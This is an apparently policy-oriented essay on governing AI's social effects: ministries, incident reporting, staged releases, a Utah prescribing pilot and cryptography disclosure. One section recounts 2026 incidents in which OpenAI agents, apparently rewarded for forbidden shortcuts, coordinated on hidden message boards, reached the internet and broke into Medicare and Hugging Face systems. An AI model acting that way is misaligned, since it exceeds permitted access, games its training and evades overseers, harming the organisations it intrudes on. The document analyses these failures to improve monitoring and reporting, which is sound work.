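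In November 2026, China's national planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. These standards could cover both how a company trains a model and how hospitals and factories use it. The agency also draws up China's economic plans, so it comes closer than any Western ministry to handling growth, jobs and safety together. The drawback is that it can settle conflicts between growth and safety internally, and outsiders may never learn of them.

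### Should one ministry own the social effects?

The table shows the main bodies in each place.

| | Who checks advanced models | Power over developers | Who helps workers | Who handles emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | AISI | Mostly voluntary cooperation | DWP and the education department, with evidence from the AI Economics Institute | The department in charge of each service, with the Cabinet Office coordinating |
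| **EU** | The Commission's AI Office | Can evaluate, restrict and fine | 27 national governments, with some EU money | National governments, with EU help |
| **United States** | CAISI | Voluntary federal agreements, and reporting duties in California | The Department of Labor and the states | The Department of Homeland Security, the states and the owners of infrastructure |
| **China** | The Cyberspace Administration | Can require assessment and registration | The ministry of human resources and social security | The ministry of emergency management |

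Each government has a named body for checking models and several bodies that deal with AI's effects on society. Britain partly departed from this pattern in 2026 by making one body responsible for studying the economic effects, but no single body is responsible for responding to them.

Spreading the response over ministries is largely right, because they already have the powers it requires. If a clerk loses her job to an AI payment agent, DWP can pay her benefits, the education department can fund a course, and the Treasury can change the tax on her next job. If a fraudster then empties her account, the financial regulator sets the rules on whether her bank must refund her. A new AI ministry would have to duplicate these functions or ask the existing ministries to act. It would also have to decide whether AI caused each redundancy, although the clerk needs help either way. AISI's experts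 specialise in AI models and have no particular reason to know how a benefits system works.

The trouble starts when one ministry pays and another gains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a course costs the education department £5,000 per clerk and saves DWP an average of £7,000 in benefits. For 10,000 clerks, the government as a whole saves

10,000 × (£7,000 − £5,000) = £20 million.

But the education department is £50 million worse off, and a minister who is short of money might reasonably refuse. More research would not change this, since the minister could refuse even if both departments agreed on every number. Somebody has to be able to move money from one budget to the other. The Treasury's share in the AI Economics Institute may therefore be more useful than the institute's data.

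The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research charity, has long wanted someone at the centre of government to take charge. Its *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026) argues that AI affects skills, health, job quality and regional inequality together, so no single department can see the whole problem. The institute welcomes the new ministers and coordinating bodies as steps in that direction.

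Some questions don't belong to any ministry. One is whether citizens would keep their influence over a state that no longer needed their taxes or labour. The AI Economics Institute studies productivity, labour markets and growth, so it could measure how much of the economy AI comes to run, but the question of citizens' influence is constitutional, and it is hard to identify an official responsible for it.

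Burnham's cabinet committee could take up questions like these and connect AISI's tests to the departments' budgets. On 30 November he announced a good deal of new spending but made none of it depend on a test result. The committee could decide now which finding about a new model, or what fall in graduate hiring, would release money, and which department would receive it.

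## Where the two tasks overlap and where they compete

A single test of an AI model serves both tasks if a government decides beforehand which result will release money for hospitals. The developer uses the result to choose safeguards, and the hospitals use it to decide how fast to repair their computers. Several other measures also serve both tasks, but the tasks need some of the same money and people, and progress on one can become an excuse for neglecting the other.

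### Measures that serve both tasks

Before outsiders can use a model, capability tests show what it can do. An engineer may need only a score to compare with a threshold, but a hospital needs to know whether the model could break into the kind of computer system the hospital runs, and roughly when criminals will be able to afford a model that good. To answer both questions, testers need tasks that resemble real systems, and the answers help only if they reach the people who run those systems.

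These tests are themselves risky. Developers often test a model without its usual safeguards to find out the most it can do, and OpenAI was running such a test when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Incident reports give warning after something has gone wrong or nearly has. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim include events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. If a second approver stops a payment agent from sending money to a stranger, a report can help the developer find the fault and help other firms watch for similar ones.

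The rules for such reports are new and vary widely. The EU's code of practice gives companies 2 to 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity, and calls for a root cause analysis, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York will require reports of critical incidents within 72 hours from January 2027, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the state's public records law will not apply to these reports. Secrecy may make companies franker, but a hospital will learn nothing from the reports unless the state turns them into warnings.

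A short deadline helps only if the law covers the incident. New York's definition includes losing control of a model only if somebody dies or is hurt, which did not happen in the OpenAI break-ins. California's law did not cover the Hugging Face hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed that law. After the hack, the company asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

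In a staged release, a developer offers a model to a few users first and then to more. Bernardi and colleagues class this as a capability-modifying intervention, but each stage also reveals faults that the tests missed and gives everyone else time to adjust. The method works only if the developer can withdraw the model, which is impossible once the parameters are public.

Developers can reserve the first stage for defenders, which lengthens the adaptation buffer. They can give defenders either the model or the flaws it has found. In July 2026 OpenAI told a software company about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Early access tends to favour large organisations, because a developer can easily find the right person at a big software company, but not at several hundred small water companies.

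A written statement of how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution, is also both an engineering target and a political choice. For example, an AI agent that handles payments might discover that its employer is paying a bribe. It could make the payment, refuse, tell a manager or write to the police. Engineers can train the agent to do any of these and test whether the training worked. But the choice affects employers, the police and anyone the agent wrongly accuses, so legislators have a reason to take an interest. Publishing the statement lets outsiders argue about the choice and check the model's behaviour against the statement, though they cannot change the text if the developer refuses.

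### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A medical pilot in Utah combines limits on an AI system with human supervision. Since 5 October 2026, the state has allowed an AI from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

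These numbers are fairly small. If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 cases, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3%. After 500 clean cases it is 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 will probably not appear at all before the weekly samples begin, because the chance of seeing it at least once in 500 cases is only

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%.

The schedule is still reasonable, because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and a wrong choice will rarely do much damage. The same schedule would be reckless for a heart drug. How much supervision doctors can give up therefore depends on how tightly the designers have restricted the system, and a regulator has to look at both together. It would also make sense for each step to depend on the physicians' findings as well as the number of patients.

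### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

It is harder to give defenders early access when almost everybody is a defender. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that America's National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The NSA wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

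In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

A software company can often fix a flaw with one update. But if a widely used encryption method is weak, banks, phone makers and governments may all have to replace it, and they need to know that they should. Keeping the details secret hinders attackers, but it also hinders most of the people who would have to replace the method.

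The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A calculation with invented numbers supports her. If ten other groups each have a 5% chance per month of finding the same weakness, the chance that at least one finds it within six months is

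1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

With only one other group, the chance would be about 26%, and secrecy would gain much more time. Goldwasser's argument therefore depends on how many others can do this work, and that number is growing as strong models spread. A sensible compromise would be to tell everyone which methods to abandon without revealing how to attack them, although even that gives attackers a hint. The NSA's advice also deserves some caution, because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones.

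### The OpenAI agent incidents

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers while the company was training and testing the agents. The best-documented break-ins are those at the Australian Medicare portal in June and Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI reports that in May, agents meant to work alone began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service. Some also found a way onto the internet. Training had probably encouraged this behaviour, because it sometimes rewarded agents that got results by forbidden means. An internal team noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related breakdown in July did not know how significant that activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that the staff on call let the evaluation continue.

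OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Many agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 problems in the test, and these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board. Agents later ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not link the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July.

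By then the Medicare breach was a month old, and OpenAI had not noticed it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and took some non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, until 10 September. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

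The table separates the main failures in the two cases.

| When | What went wrong | Kind of failure | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spring** | Training sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions. | Technical | Rewarding agents that report an impossible task and stop |
| **Late May** | A team saw warning signs, but their significance did not reach the people who later needed to know. | Institutional | A rule about whom to tell |
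| **19 June** | An agent broke into the Medicare portal and OpenAI did not notice. | Technical | Better monitoring, and a more secure portal |
| **27 June** | Staff received an alarm and let the test run. | Institutional | A duty to pause unless they could show that the alarm was false |
| **11–12 July** | Agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that lacked OpenAI's usual safeguards. | Both | Running the existing monitors on internal tests |
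| **12 August–10 September** | OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach but had not told Australia. | Institutional | A legal deadline for reporting |
| **10–19 September** | The warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. | Institutional | A named contact who could alert senior officials |

The July failure belongs to both kinds because OpenAI already had suitable monitors but was not using them on these tests. A company needs someone to decide where its monitors must run, as well as the ability to build them. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it improved that monitoring with hindsight, so the estimate may be somewhat optimistic. It also found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure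 in this test.

In the Medicare case, 54 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's internal record of it, 29 more before OpenAI wrote to Australia, and nine more before the prime minister's office heard:

54 + 29 + 9 = 92 days.

A 72-hour deadline, if it had applied, would have cut the 29 days to three and the total to 66. Faster action by officials would have saved about a week. The largest part of the delay came before the company knew what had happened, and a deadline doesn't start until then.

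OpenAI sent its email to an address where members of the public report security problems, and nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told Australian MPs that staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). His explanation shows how the division between the two tasks can cause harm. The engineers told other engineers about a flaw in a server, when the government needed to know that a foreign company's AI had broken into a national institution.

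Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that Kwon said OpenAI had learned it is "better to inform, even with partial information", and promised to notify victims immediately in future. Kwon also supported mandatory reporting. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) calls the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". Government computers had been broken into before, though not by this kind of intruder. Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, said that AI companies may not know how far existing rules cover them.

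Outside investigators can help with both tasks by showing engineers why a company's AI agents misbehaved and giving the public an account that the company did not write alone. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

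The agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading each for ten seconds would take 194 hours, but three people working eight hours a day for six days have only 144 hours. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed, apart from removals noted in the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also admits that, while drafting and editing, it kept in mind that companies might not invite investigators again. OpenAI's own investigation and plans for improvement were outside the agreed scope, so outsiders examined the agents' behaviour much more closely than the decisions of the people who were supposed to stop them.

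METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI accepts that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment. A useful standard would have to cover both the model's behavior and the company's response.

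### Product features as social capacity

Companies that sell AI agents also affect how well their customers can cope when an agent fails. Simons and colleagues adapted the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, which assesses countries, to assess companies. They tried out their 16 indicators on Microsoft by searching 21 of its public documents for 306 terms and analysing 142 relevant passages.

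| Capacity | Indicators | What Microsoft's documents showed |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability** | How widely customers use the agents, how much the agents may do alone, whether the company presents them as workers, and which uses it forbids | Microsoft promotes "digital workers". Many sensitive uses lead to an internal review instead of a ban. |
| **Coping** | Ways to halt an agent, logs of its actions, human review of risky decisions, and repair of the harm | Logging was strong. There was no commitment to an emergency shutdown. |
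| **Adaptive** | Agents' identities and permissions, incident disclosure, rewards for finding faults, risk thresholds, capability tests, and outside red teams | Identity controls and testing were strong. Incident disclosure was thin. |
| **Transformative** (part of adaptive) | Defensive AI tools, and controls that customers can adjust | Defensive products were a dominant theme. |

A product feature counts as social capacity if it helps people outside the company that makes it prevent a failure or recover from one. In the accounts office, for example, a log of the payment agent's actions would help the firm trace missing money. Counting the log as social capacity is reasonable, but the firm needs it only because it bought the agent. A supplier who loses money through the agent's mistake but never bought anything from Microsoft may get no help from the log.

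The first row partly corrects for this by recording how much the company adds to society's exposure. But the framework does not subtract one row from another, and nobody knows how many logs would make up for a million new agents. Simons and colleagues acknowledge that a company can manage its own risks well while selling something harmful, and give the example of a tobacco company that can survive any recession.

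Several of the indicators, such as capability tests and outside red teams, are ordinary technical safety work. A developer could therefore improve its resilience profile a good deal by working only on its own product. Because the two tasks overlap here, anyone adding up spending on each would have to avoid counting the shared work twice.

Microsoft's documents covered an indicator best when it suited the company's products, as with identity controls and security software, and worst when a commitment might cost the company money, such as compensating people whom an agent had harmed. The documents usually used "remediation" to mean repairing computer systems. This evidence comes from one company's public statements, and Microsoft may do more than it discloses or less than it promises. Simons and colleagues suggest checking whether companies with better coverage have fewer or milder incidents,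 which would be a much stronger test.

### Money and people

A grant to prepare society for AI uses money that could have gone to alignment, but total funding for the two tasks has been growing. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, more than half as much as the first $130 million in grants from the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme. METR plans to use the money to study what AI can do on its own, evaluate monitoring systems and investigate incidents, among other things, and much of this work serves both tasks.

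This growth makes it less likely that one task is depriving the other of resources, but does not rule it out. A better test would be to ask what each funder would have paid for otherwise.

Competition for people is probably more serious, at least in computer security. After the July attack, OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Hospitals and benefits offices need people with similar skills, and *Preparedness* (Vighi 2026) reports that major security firms were turning clients away during the autumn's attacks. Training more experts takes years, and in the meantime AI developers can usually pay more than hospitals.

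Most of the work does not compete for the same people. A bank regulator who writes refund rules could not easily switch to interpretability research, and few alignment researchers know how to run a job centre. Governments can ease the shortage of security staff by having one team serve many small hospitals, or by giving defenders AI tools that do some of their work.

### Does preparation invite riskier releases?

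Bernardi and colleagues argue that a society that has adapted can enjoy more of the benefits of open-weight models, because it has other ways to limit the harm. A developer could use this argument to justify releasing a model sooner or with fewer safeguards.

Sometimes that would be right. In the earlier phishing example, safeguards on the model saved $5 million when society was unprepared, but only $625,000 when firms and banks had good defences. Safeguards costing $1 million would be worth buying only in the first case.

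The developer doesn't bear the loss. Economists call it moral hazard when someone takes more risk because others will pay if it goes wrong. Suppose the safeguards cost only $100,000. They would still save the prepared society $625,000, but the savings would go to the firms and banks, while the developer would pay for the safeguards. A developer that cared only about its profits would leave them out and justify the decision by citing the banks' strong fraud departments.

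There is little direct evidence that this has happened. The nearest case is OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and leave much of the problem to society. But OpenAI did not show that society could cope, so this looks more like handing over a problem than relying on good preparation. OpenAI's partial pause over Astra suggests the opposite, since the company slowed down to its own disadvantage.

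A developer that cites society's defences as a reason to release a model should have to name those defences and show that they work, for instance with results from banks that have tried to stop AI-written fraud. This requirement is sound in principle but hard to apply, because researchers have hardly tested most defences against AI, and a national preparedness score cannot yet show how much risk a country can absorb. Even very good defences would not justify relaxing safeguards on a model that could help someone start an epidemic, since one attempt might still get through.

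### Safer systems may spread faster

Technical safety can also make preparing society harder. Suppose 1,000 firms use a payment agent that makes ten wrong payments a year at each firm, or 10,000 altogether. The developer reduces this to two per firm, and 10,000 firms now buy the agent. The total doubles to 20,000 wrong payments a year, and ten times as many firms may no longer need their clerks.

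Some evidence supports the first step in this argument. Simons and colleagues cite recent surveys and reports from three consulting firms, which found that organisations struggle to expand their use of agents more because of governance and organisational problems than because of technical limits. If better controls removed those problems, adoption would probably speed up. Distrust may also slow adoption. Pearlman cites an August 2026 survey in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and only 17% as an opportunity.

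None of this is a good reason to keep AI unsafe. Unsafe systems would still spread where people were careless or desperate, and they would harm each user more. Governments can limit adoption directly while engineers keep improving the system. California kept Waymo's cars off freeways while they carried passengers in cities, and Utah let its new prescriber treat only acne at first. Such limits are harder to set for a payment agent, because any firm can start using one without asking a regulator.

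### Who pays for preparation?

When OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach, the agency's analysts worked overnight to investigate, and the government then set up a task force. Australian taxpayers presumably pay for most of this work. Simons and colleagues found a milder case at Microsoft, whose guidance on recommended uses left customers with much of the responsibility for safe deployment.

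The public should bear part of the cost, because hospitals also need backups against fires and ordinary criminals, and people outside the AI companies will share in the technology's benefits. But when a developer's AI agent breaks into an agency's systems, there is no good reason for the agency to pay. Liability law could make the developer pay instead, which would also give it a reason to prevent the next breach. OpenAI's offer to help strengthen Australia's cyber defences is welcome, but an apology and a voluntary offer are weaker than a duty to pay. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios, so the courts may eventually provide better evidence of how much liability can do.

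Liability works poorly for harms that build up from many companies' products. If a town's accounting offices stopped hiring, for example, a court could not easily decide which developer owed the town money. Taxes or an industry-wide levy would suit such cases better.

Vighi objects more broadly that preparedness protects the political economy that created the danger. He thinks practical people judge a response by how quickly it deals with the symptoms, and so never ask why society depends on a few fragile systems or who profits from building them. Warnings of an AI-driven cyber crisis also increase demand for security products, which are sometimes sold by the same companies that sell the AI.

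Some evidence supports the last point. Microsoft's defensive products were a dominant theme in the documents that Simons and colleagues studied, and Britain's new biosecurity laboratory will depend partly on credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Vighi argues both that a crisis would expose an AI bubble and that expecting a crisis would help keep the bubble inflated. Since either outcome fits his account, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

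Someone who missed a benefit payment after November's attack in Britain needs the money whatever caused the attack. Preparing to pay her doesn't stop anyone from addressing those causes, although a government that restores payments quickly may feel less pressure to address them. The Australian case is moderately encouraging because the breach gave the government another reason to seek a dedicated AI safety law in 2027, and the documents released to parliament showed voters how long OpenAI and Australian officials had taken to act.
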